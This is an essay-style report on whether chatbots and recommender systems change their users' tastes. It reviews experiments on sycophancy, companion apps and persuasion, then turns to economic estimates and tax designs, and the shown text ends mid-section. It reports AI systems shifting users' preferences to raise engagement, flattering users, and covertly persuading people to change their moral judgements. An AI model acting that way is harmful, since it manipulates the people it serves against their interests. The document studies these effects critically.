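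Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, put this into a simple model. A user with tastes u gets value u·x from an item x, so an item scores higher the better it fits his tastes. For a recommender trained on long-term engagement, the target is the total

u₁·x₁ + u₂·x₂ + … + u_T·x_T

One way to raise the total is to find items that suit the user. But the user's tastes each day depend partly on what they saw before, so the total also rises if those tastes become easier to satisfy.

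The researchers tried this on simulated users, whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see, as in the theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, which made the users easier to engage. The table gives average engagement scores for three recommenders.

| Recommender | By users' current tastes | By their original tastes |
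|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Trained on long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender was the best of the three when judged by the tastes it had produced, but worth nothing to users when judged by the tastes they started with. The penalty applied to items that suited users' current tastes but not their original ones, or not the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. It reduced engagement by about 30%. Training on immediate engagement also shifted tastes, though less, so optimising over a shorter period doesn't remove the problem.

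The simulation shows that the incentive exists, but not how strong the effect is in real products. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes, and wrote that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have in practice. Since then, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* has extended the argument to AI systems in general, and several teams have run large trials with chatbots and real people.

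Chatbots can shift tastes by a less direct route. Developers typically collect ratings of replies from short conversations and train the model to produce more of what the raters like. The conversations end before anyone's tastes could change, so this training can't reward changing them. But raters like warmth and agreement, and a person who gets both every day for months may come to expect them. Models do seem to have moved toward warmth and agreement. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

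### Flattery that brought choices closer together

A chatbot that agrees with people might make them less willing to change their minds. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this on an unusually wide range of choices. In March 2026 the study recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten of 30 decision tasks, most with real money at stake. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, and working out somebody's tax bill.

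After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them, task by task, to one of three conditions:

- no conversation
- a conversation of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot
- the same with a chatbot told to make people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it

Then came the final decision. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

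The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Even so, it brought people's choices closer together. Without a conversation, people who had leaned towards a higher answer chose answers 1.03 standard deviations above those of people who had leaned towards a lower one. The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's answers by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.10, narrowing the gap by 0.22, to about 0.81. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

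The extra flattery cancelled nearly all of the narrowing. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was only 0.03 narrower than with no conversation, which could be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that an ordinary chatbot also mentions things people have overlooked, and that this usually outweighs the flattery. Two other results support this explanation. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and in all kinds of task people became surer of their choices.

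Users didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. Users wanted the same chatbot again after about 65% of all conversations, but the rate was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic one. To see whether other products were worse, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 more models from eight companies. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but about two thirds did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and this tendency showed no clear increase after 2024. Frequent AI users weren't more vulnerable, and the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly.

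This is strong evidence against the idea that everyday AI advice generally distorts decisions, but much weaker evidence about tastes. Participants made their choices within minutes of the conversation, in tasks that most people had never seen before, so the conversation probably changed their understanding of the task. The measure is also the gap between two groups with opposite leanings, which wouldn't change if a chatbot moved both groups the same way by the same amount. A product that made all its users a little keener on it would have that kind of effect.

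The gap showed signs of widening in only one task, which concerned a consumer taste, namely how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. That may well be chance, since one or two such results would be expected among 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann think that flattery could do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

### Quarrels, and how much flattery people like

Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophantic chatbots affect people's views of personal quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot came away surer that they had been in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved of what they had done, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale (25%). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by half a point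 (10%). In the other two experiments, people read a reply about an imaginary quarrel, and those who read a sycophantic reply were less willing to repair the relationship, by 21% in one experiment and 28% in the other.

These are effects on beliefs and intentions, measured immediately after a single exposure. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot talking people into an apology. The conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann is therefore smaller than it looks. The more flattering of their two chatbots also left people closer to where they had started. But they also included a comparison with no advice, which showed that ordinary advice helped. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for quarrels.

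The studies also seem to disagree about how much flattery people want. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic chatbot than to the disapproving one. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more flattery than usual. These results are compatible if people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it.

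Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth on a scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest) and found that users liked it most at about 0.5. The typical model released in 2025 would have scored 0.28. Competition for users therefore probably won't make chatbots ever more ingratiating, but it could still lead to a harmful level of warmth, because users also grew most attached to the chatbot at around the setting they liked best.

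### Weeks of conversation

A single conversation is too short for a habit or a taste to form, but the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks. It gave 1,364 American participants either no chatbot or a flattering, neutral or challenging one to talk to every other day. Those with a chatbot rated how inclined they were to take personal matters to it and to people close to them. They still preferred people, but on a seven-point scale this preference was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one.

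That is close to a measure of tastes, but the difference appeared early and persisted for the rest of the three weeks, which suggests that people quickly learned what the chatbot was like. If a taste had been growing with use, the difference would presumably have kept growing. But people's sense that the AI understood them rose throughout, and it rose faster with the flattering chatbot.

The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues gives more reason to think repetition matters. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. A relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship (1.3 points out of 100, against about 6 in the four-week trial). At the end of each trial, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI. People in the four-week trial had twice the odds of doing so (44%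 did) as people who had talked to it once. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

The topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the chatbot's manner. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up 7.5 points more interested in future AI companionship than people assigned to discuss politics. Neither the relationship-seeking chatbot nor the emotional topics improved mental health over the month. People who discussed emotional topics finished with very slightly worse mental health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

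Averages could hide larger effects on a few people. The 23% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less may be an example. However, the researchers grouped people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, and with noisy ratings some people will land in every group by chance. The difference between chatbots is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of an aloof one, about one more showed this pattern. When the topics were also emotional, it was about one more for every 11.

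The month-long ChatGPT trial that found a shift towards choosing AI for personal conversations also measured loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports those results. People who discussed personal topics ended the trial slightly less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked (by 0.06 on a five-point scale), even though personal topics were what moved people towards confiding in an AI. Preferring to confide in an AI and being upset without it seem to be different things, so a regulator who measured only dependence could miss a change in preferences.

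People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they chose how long to talk, so heavier use may have been a cause or a result of these differences. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the small fall in socialising over the month may have had other causes, such as the season. Participants also talked to the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, barely more than the five minutes the researchers had asked for.

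### People who use companion apps

Companion apps probably have the heaviest users, and the evidence on them is mostly observational. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and found that people who mainly wanted companionship from it reported lower well-being than other users (a standardised coefficient of −0.48). More intense use overall was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use the app for companionship, so loneliness may explain part of the pattern. The survey asked people only once, and about how they felt, so it doesn't show whether the app changed what they wanted.

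In the survey, only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of them may have come for entertainment and formed a bond they hadn't planned, which would be a change in their tastes. Others were surely describing a role they were playing, since role-play is much of what the app is for.

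In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions for signs of addiction. Strong attachment appeared in 15% of the interactions with AI romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was more common with companions acting as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). If that is right, rules aimed at romantic chatbots would miss some of this disruption. But the people who post in such communities are unusual, the researchers inferred the signs from text, and posts can't show what would have happened without the app.

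Experiments with companion apps have mostly measured mood. In a seven-day trial in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session, and on four of the seven days they felt less lonely than a control group. The analysis included only people who finished all seven days, who may have been those who liked the app most. This relief is a benefit and may be one reason people come back, but it does not show whether their tastes changed.

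### Does any of it last?

Preference change, as defined here, has to last. Only two of these experiments looked at people again after a break.

| Experiment | Time with the AI | What it measured | Did the effect outlast use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Up to 4 minutes per task | Choices, confidence | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply or one conversation | Beliefs, intentions | Not tested |
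| Shi and colleagues, laboratory | 5 minutes | Stated preference for AI or human | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues and Fang and colleagues, ChatGPT trial | 28 days | Stated preference, loneliness, dependence, time with people | Not tested |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Stated preference, social satisfaction, time with people | Not tested |
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | 4 weeks | Liking, attachment, stated preference, mood, mental health | Not tested |
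| Kirk and colleagues, parallel trial | One conversation | Stated preference, mental health | No effect a month later |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 7 days | Mood | Not tested |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Brief conversations | Moral judgements | Yes, larger after two weeks |

The exception is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). In its experiment, 53 people judged a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four with a chatbot given no such instruction. The instructed chatbot shifted judgements in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later the shifts were 1.0 to 2.1 standard deviations. The uninstructed chatbot didn't change participants' judgements. Participants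 didn't notice that the instructed chatbot was trying to persuade them.

This finding is serious because moral judgements are closer to values than to knowledge of a product. But the effects are five to ten times as large as in the big trials, and the sample was only 53, so the result calls for some caution. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade. The experiment suggests that a company could change what people value if it tried. It gives no reason to think that ordinary chatbots do so by accident, and the results from the uninstructed chatbot are mild evidence that they don't.

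For ordinary products, it seems safe to say that using an AI for personal conversations makes people more willing to use it that way again. Shi, Ibrahim, Kirk and their respective colleagues all found this, using different models and questions. It is much less clear how much of the shift comes from changed tastes and how much from learning. Shi and colleagues found that people chose between an AI and a human mostly by how supportive and how judgemental they expected each to be, which fits learning. The British trials offer weak evidence for changed tastes, because the effect of one conversation didn't last a month, as something learned should.

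A better trial would give people a chatbot for some months, take it away for a few more, and then offer them a real choice between talking to it and talking to a person. It would also need a comparison group who knew everything the users had learned about the chatbot but had not used it themselves. If the two groups chose differently, that would be good evidence of a lasting change in tastes. Economists have put a price on the harm from social media using field experiments in which people gave it up, and these show that such breaks are practical.

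### What advertising adds to the incentive

How much harm a product does by changing its users' tastes depends partly on what its maker gains from the change, which depends on how the maker charges. If a conversation costs a chatbot company 3 cents to run, a user who grows attached and goes from 100 conversations a month to 200 costs the company an extra $3 a month.

| How the company earns | Monthly profit at 100 conversations | Monthly profit at 200 conversations |
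|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $17 | $14 |
| Advertising at 5 cents a conversation | $2 | $4 |

With the subscription, the extra conversations cost the company money. Her attachment is still profitable if it stops her from cancelling, since one more month is worth at least $14, but the company has no reason to want more of her time than it takes to keep her. A company that relies on advertising or charges by the message gains from every additional conversation.

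ChatGPT has carried advertising since early 2026. By February of that year it had 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. By the reasoning above, advertising gives OpenAI a stronger interest in how long people talk to the chatbot. Before the ads, the main commercial interest was in how much users wanted the chatbot itself. Now advertisers will also pay to influence which other products users want, such as shoes or holidays.

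Advertising gives a company a reason to increase the time people spend with its chatbot, even if it keeps the advertisements separate from the answers. An advertisement beside an answer may change people's tastes no more than one beside a newspaper article. But if the company tests two versions of a model and releases the one that brings in more revenue, and revenue depends on use, then advertising has helped to shape the model even though no advertiser changed an answer. The risk is greater if the answers themselves promote products, because a chatbot told to persuade people can evidently do so without their noticing.

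Companion apps had this interest before chatbots carried advertisements. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list engagement targets and commercial incentives among the likely causes of harm, and cite XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. They also point out that relationships with an AI have no natural end, whereas people move away, fall out or die. Such a relationship is valuable to a company that charges by the month. The paper offers hypotheses for others to test and contains no new data.

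None of the trials above varied how the company made its money, so the effect of advertising on users' tastes is inferred from companies' incentives. Companies have reasons to hold back, since users who feel manipulated may leave, and some have already sued. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, so a company can win users by making its chatbot more useful. Their comparison of 54 models found a flat trend in sycophancy, but it used data from no later than March 2026, when advertising in ChatGPT was only weeks old and the industry was funded mostly by subscriptions and investors.

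## Can the harm be measured in money?

Economists can estimate what people lose by using a product more than they meant to, and what its popularity costs everyone else. Their best figures are for social media, where overuse may cost Americans about $20 billion a year. But these methods don't put a price on a change in taste, because they rely on choices people make after the product has influenced them.

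### Paying people to use social media less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song developed the most complete method, using a 2020 experiment. They recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on six products that people find especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day on them.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, this group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Without habits, their use would presumably have gone straight back up.

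To measure self-control problems, the study gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting their own daily time limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks, and 78% of the group still had limits that constrained them in the final weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People who already used the apps as much as they planned to would have little reason to pay for it.

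Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. When people set limits, their use fell by about half that, 24 minutes a day. The estimate is higher because, in the paper's model, using the apps less also weakens the habit. Their estimates imply that a lasting cut of one minute a day leads to a further cut of about half a minute, then another quarter of a minute, and so on, until the initial 24 minutes has doubled to 48.

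Allcott and colleagues observed the 16%, but the 31% depends on a model that their experiment gives some reason to doubt. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. They suggest that people's motivation to keep to their limits may have faded faster than the habit did. However, most of the alternative versions of the model they tried gave larger effects.

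### From minutes to dollars

The payments show how much people cut their use in response to money, and the limits show how much less they would use the apps if they could stick to their plans. Together, these results give an estimate of the tax that would bring use down to the level participants would choose in advance. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so cutting it by a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, and a tax with the same effect would be 24.3/60 of $2.68, or $1.09 an hour. Allcott and colleagues report the same figure, and their other ways of estimating it give between about $1 and $3.

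The $1.09 is the loss on the last minute of overuse. The first minute costs the user almost nothing, because she was nearly willing to plan for it. If demand is a straight line, the average loss is half of $1.09, and the national figure is calculated from that average.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per hour of overuse | $1.09 ÷ 2 | about $0.54 |
| Loss per person per day | 24.3 minutes at that rate | $0.22 |
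| Loss per person per three weeks | $0.22 × 21 | $4.62 |
| Loss across the United States per year | $4.62 × 52/3 × 254 million users | $20.3 billion |

The last line comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's policy paper *Digital addiction* (2026), which updates the number of users. The $4.62 is close to the $4.20 that participants would give up for the time-limit tool, which is reassuring because the $4.20 comes from a separate set of choices.

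The $4.62 covers only the 24.3 minutes, not the full 48 minutes a day of long-run overuse. Spreading it over all 48 minutes, which add up to 16.8 hours in three weeks, gives an average of about 27 cents an hour and a marginal price of about 55 cents, both half what they should be. Nobody has a comparable dollar figure for the full 48 minutes, because it would depend on how the habit itself affects people's lives.

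The hourly price is best read as an illustration. It is based on data from Android users who answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos took over much of social media. It also averages over very different people. According to the policy paper, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also spent about half of the time freed by the limits on other apps on the same phone, which may have been only slightly better uses of it.

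Even taken at face value, $20.3 billion is small beside what social media seems to be worth. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that individual platforms produce from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. People can use a product more than they would like and still be much better off with it. Simply subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, though, because people who say how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month probably already allow for some of the time they expect to waste on it.

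### What users would pay for everyone to leave

Overuse is an internality, a cost that users impose on themselves. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, set out to measure a cost that users impose on other people. In 2023 they asked American college students about going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, under rules that gave the students an incentive to answer truthfully. The table shows their average answers.

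| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, to leave alone | Ask for $55 | Ask for $47 |
| Users, to leave when other students at their university have been asked to leave too | Ask for $39 | Ask for $37 |
| Users, for all participating students to leave, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Non-users, for all participating students to leave | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

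The first and third rows don't contradict each other, because they compare the app with different things. A student who leaves alone misses what everyone else is doing, which she wouldn't if everyone left. Suppose that being on TikTok is worth *a* to her and being off it while others are on is worth *b*, both measured against a world without TikTok. Then *a* − *b* = $55 and *a* = −$24, so *b* = −$79. She is $24 worse off than if TikTok didn't exist, but she would be $79 worse off if she alone quit, so she stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Measures of consumer surplus normally include only the $55.

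The $79 is a cost that other users impose on her, so it fits the textbook definition of an externality much better than overuse does. It is also similar in size to the $65 that actual non-users would pay. Students might have answered this way because they dislike technology companies or think other people spend too long on their phones. To check, the researchers put the same questions to users of navigation apps, who on average wanted those apps to keep existing.

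The result is less secure for Instagram than for TikTok. The average Instagram user would pay $6 to be rid of it, but the median user would want to be paid about $10, and the Instagram sample included only 25 non-users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a study that might switch off their accounts, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. The mass switch-off never took place, because it required two thirds of a university's students to sign up. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of it happening at 45% on average, so they seem to have taken the question fairly seriously.

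### Why a changed taste doesn't show up

The user who gave up evenings with her friends for a companion app used to value an evening with them at $20. She now values it at $10, and an evening with the app at $11 after the fee.

If she plans to spend Friday with the app and does so, the method of Allcott and colleagues would put her loss at zero, because her behaviour matches her plans and she wouldn't set a time limit or pay for a tool to set one. If a researcher asked how much she would need to be paid to go without the app for an evening, she would say $1, the difference in value between her two options. That dollar would count as consumer surplus, even though she is $17 worse off by her old tastes.

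The measured surplus can even grow with the damage. If another year with the app reduced the value of an evening with friends to $4, she would ask for $7 to give up the app instead of $1. The app would seem more valuable, although it had only made her alternative worse. Ordinary surplus figures for TikTok are misleading in much the same way, since the payment people ask for depends on both how good it is to have the product and how bad it is to be without it. With TikTok, researchers can correct the figure by asking how much people would want if everyone left at once, because the fear of missing out would disappear too. But if companion apps disappeared tomorrow, the user would still enjoy her friends only half as much as she used to, at least for a while.

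The model that Allcott and colleagues use has a place for this kind of harm, but their experiment can't fill it. In the model, past use builds up a stock of habit, and each extra unit of habit changes a person's welfare by

ζx + φ

where x is how much she uses the product now. The term ζ is the extent to which the habit makes further use more attractive. The researchers can estimate it from how long people's use stayed low after the payments stopped. The term φ covers whatever else the habit does to her, for better or worse, such as spoiling her evenings with friends. In the simpler version of the model, φ has no effect on how much she uses the product. Two people could behave identically throughout the experiment although the habit was improving one life and damaging the other. Allcott and colleagues say that for this reason they can't do a full welfare analysis. After a longer break from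 social media, people might find more peace of mind or might regret the contact they had lost.

This gap also affects the tax on an internality, −(1 − μ)f, where f is the effect of present use on later enjoyment and μ is the weight people give to that effect. The experiment gives some evidence about μ. Participants who knew three weeks ahead that they would be paid to cut down had a reason to start early and weaken the habit, but they hardly did. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people acted as if they gave habit only about a tenth of its full weight, even though they predicted its effects quite accurately when asked. So μ may be around 0.1 for social media. But f depends on φ, and without φ a regulator can't tell whether the tax should be large, small or negative.

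The full harm could therefore be more or less than $1.09. If social media also makes people enjoy other things less, the right price is higher. If people are learning to get more out of social media, as they might with a musical instrument, the price could be lower.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

The best-developed dollar figures for chatbots are estimates of consumer surplus. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average payment users required rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Across 115 million users, the March figure comes to $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual total at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since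 March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

The choices were hypothetical, and a small group accounts for much of the total. In March 2026 half of users would have accepted about $11 to give up AI for a month, while 12% turned down even $500. How often people used AI was the best predictor of how much they asked for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the rise in value unsurprising given how much the models had improved. Those improvements probably explain most of the rise, but the value would also have risen if people had become more attached to chatbots or less able to do without them. The researchers note that their figures leave out "digital addiction" and any loss of expertise.

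There is also some evidence in dollars that other people's use of AI creates pressure to use it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for a teenage child's education, with a real chance of having to pay. Their offers rose by about $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers in their state who used AI, so a rise from 20% to 80% added about $11 to their offers, or more than 60%. Yet 44% of the parents said they would prefer that no students be allowed to use AI, as did 57% of those who had read that it could weaken students' quantitative reasoning.

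Follow-up experiments suggested that parents feared their children would fall behind, rather than simply assuming that a popular tool must be good. This looks like the beginning of a TikTok-style trap, although the researchers didn't ask what parents would pay for every student to stop using the tool. The experiments also concern competition at school, which may have little in common with how people come to prefer a chatbot's company.

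The experiment with payments and time limits would be fairly easy to repeat with chatbots, but the hourly price might not carry over. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots differed from others in how often they used chatbots and how their use had changed over time, but not significantly in how long their sessions lasted. If that holds more widely, a price per hour would miss much of the problem, since someone who consults a chatbot for a minute forty times a day would pay less than someone who spends one long evening a week with it.

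### Asking people before they start, or long after they stop

One possible fix is to ask people what a product is worth to them before they have used it. *PRISM-X* (2026) has a suitable method. After each of four conversations, participants bid for a weekly subscription to the AI models they had tried, and those who bid at least the cost price could get access at that price. Researchers could collect such bids before the first conversation and again after several months, but they would need to ask the same question each time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked what people would accept to give up AI. If established users were asked that question, they might demand far more than they would have bid as newcomers, like the hunters asked about a duck habitat, even if their tastes hadn't changed.

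A newcomer also doesn't know what she is bidding for. If her bid rises from $3 to $11, she may have acquired a taste for the product or just learned that it is good. It would help to ask about the change directly, such as how much she would need to be paid to accept enjoying her friends half as much in a year. But people have little practice answering such questions, and researchers couldn't check the answers against actual purchases. Newcomers are also becoming hard to find, at least for general assistants. Parents in the study of AI subscriptions reported that 93% of their teenagers had already been exposed to AI tools.

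Another possibility is to have people stop using a product for long enough that their old tastes return. The social media experiment's estimates imply that about 30% of a habit survives three weeks without use, so about 9% would survive six weeks and less than 3% nine weeks. If attachment to a chatbot faded as quickly, a break of two or three months would be long enough. But that rate comes from people who cut down for three weeks and may not have changed very deeply. The policy paper acknowledges that the experiment captured the effects of at most six weeks of reduced use.

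A long break can reveal only changes that wear off. If an app had permanently reduced someone's interest in other people, she would value it as highly after the break as before, and the researchers might conclude that it had not changed her. The people they most want to study may also refuse to take part or demand a lot of money, as suggested by the 12% who turned down $500 for a month's break.

When only one person takes a break, the alternatives may also look worse than they would if everyone stopped. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that other social apps gained more value when everybody lost TikTok than when a single user did. Evenings with friends could also be worth more if everyone stopped, because more friends would be free.

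The most promising fix seems to be a randomly chosen comparison group that doesn't use the product. Researchers would give some people a companion app for several months, then ask both groups to value an evening with friends and an evening with the app. They could offer people real money to miss an evening out. With the figures above, those without the app would value an evening with friends at $20 and those with it at $10. This would help separate changes in taste from learning, because finding out that a chatbot is good company is a reason to value the chatbot more, but not to enjoy one's friends less. Both groups would have to compare the evening out with the same alternative, such as an evening at home without the app. Otherwise, friends would seem to lose value merely because app users had something else to do.

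Researchers have already tried parts of this design without the money. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to a companion chatbot or to word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing. People who start using a chatbot because a researcher asked them to may not grow very attached to it, so a trial could miss what happens to those who seek one out.

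*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) covers a longer period, following up with participants a year after an experiment that assigned five weeks of social and emotional AI use. But its comparison group kept using AI as usual during the experiment, and a group that avoided AI altogether for a year would be hard to recruit and probably unusual. Withholding one companion app, or one feature such as memory of past conversations, may be easier than withholding all AI.

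Such a trial could show that an app had lowered the value of an evening with friends by $10 and raised the value of an evening with the app by $8. A regulator would still have to decide whether to judge the change by the old tastes or the new ones, but would know how much the two answers differed. If they differed by only a few cents an evening, the choice would hardly affect a tax.

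## What could be taxed, and would a tax change product design?

A tax changes a product's design only if the company can lower its bill by redesigning the product. Britain's soft drinks levy charges more for drinks with more sugar, and manufacturers responded by taking sugar out. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much an AI product changes what its users want, so most proposed taxes fall on things that are easier to count, such as minutes, advertising revenue or the amount of text a model produces. Those taxes apply to useful features as well as harmful ones, which in a simple model removes most of the benefit.

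### A company with two kinds of feature

Suppose a company can add v units of useful features to a chatbot, such as better answers, and m units of taste-shifting features, such as messages that make users uneasy about leaving. Each unit of either kind brings in one unit of engagement, which earns the company 10. The features cost v²/2 and m²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. Users gain 2 from each unit of v and lose 4 from each unit of m.

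The company's profit is

10(v + m) − v²/2 − m²/2

and it is highest at v = m = 10. The company then makes 100 and users lose 20, for a total of 80. Society as a whole gets 12 from a unit of v (10 for the company and 2 for users) and 6 from a unit of m, so total welfare is

12v − v²/2 + 6m − m²/2

This peaks at 90, when v = 12 and m = 6. Some taste-shifting features remain even at that point, for the same reason that the smoky factory should keep making its first four tonnes.

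A regulator who knows that a unit of m causes harm of 4 might set a tax of 4 on every unit of engagement. The company would then keep 6 per unit and cut both kinds of feature to 6. That is the right level for m but half the right level for v, and total welfare is 72, lower than with no tax.

| Policy | v | m | Company | Users | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 10 | 100 | −20 | 0 | 80 |
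| Tax of 1 on all engagement | 9 | 9 | 81 | −18 | 18 | 81 |
| Tax of 4 on all engagement | 6 | 6 | 36 | −12 | 48 | 72 |
| Tax of 4 on m only | 10 | 6 | 68 | −4 | 24 | 88 |
| Tax of 4 on m, subsidy of 2 on v | 12 | 6 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The best tax on all engagement is 1. Each unit of tax removes one unit of v, which makes users worse off by 2, and one unit of m, which makes them better off by 4, so users gain an average of 1 per unit removed. The best rate would be higher if companies cut taste-shifting features more readily than useful ones, and lower or even negative if they cut useful features first.

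A tax that falls only on m gets most of the possible gain, and a less accurate tax can still be worthwhile. If auditors correctly label 90% of taste-shifting features but also wrongly label 30% of useful ones, the best tax on labelled features is about 3.3 a unit, an average of 3 on m and 1 on v. The company then chooses v = 9 and m = 7, and welfare rises to 85, which achieves half of the possible gain.

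The two kinds of feature may not be separable, however. In the British trials by Kirk and colleagues, users grew most attached to a chatbot at about the level of warmth they liked best, so the same warmth may be both v and m. If every unit of v came with a unit of m, the best attainable outcome would be 81, and the tax of 1 on all engagement would achieve it. This crude tax would then be as good as any other, but the gain would be very small.

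The figure of 4 also assumes that someone has decided which preferences count. Users may lose nothing from m if their welfare is judged by their new tastes.

### Taxing heavy use

In *Online Platforms & Mental Health* (2022), Carnovale and Ramirez proposed charging a platform for each user who spends more than an agreed amount of time on it. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, give the formula as

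T = t(x₁) + t(x₂) + … + t(x_N)

where t(x) = 0 if x < x̄, and t(x) = f(x − x̄) if x ≥ x̄

Here N is the number of users, xᵢ is the time user i spends on the platform, x̄ is the threshold, and f sets how fast the charge rises beyond it. With a threshold of 60 minutes a day and a charge of 1 cent a minute, the company owes 30 cents for a user who spends 90 minutes on the platform and nothing for one who spends 50.

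Carnovale and Ramirez tied the charge f to what the platform earns from an extra minute of use, rather than to the harm to mental health, which they thought too difficult to price. If the charge took all of those earnings, minutes beyond the threshold would be worth nothing to the platform, and it might stop sending notifications to people close to the threshold.

Belgroun and colleagues add a second charge for notifications, since frequent interruptions break up people's attention even if each one is short:

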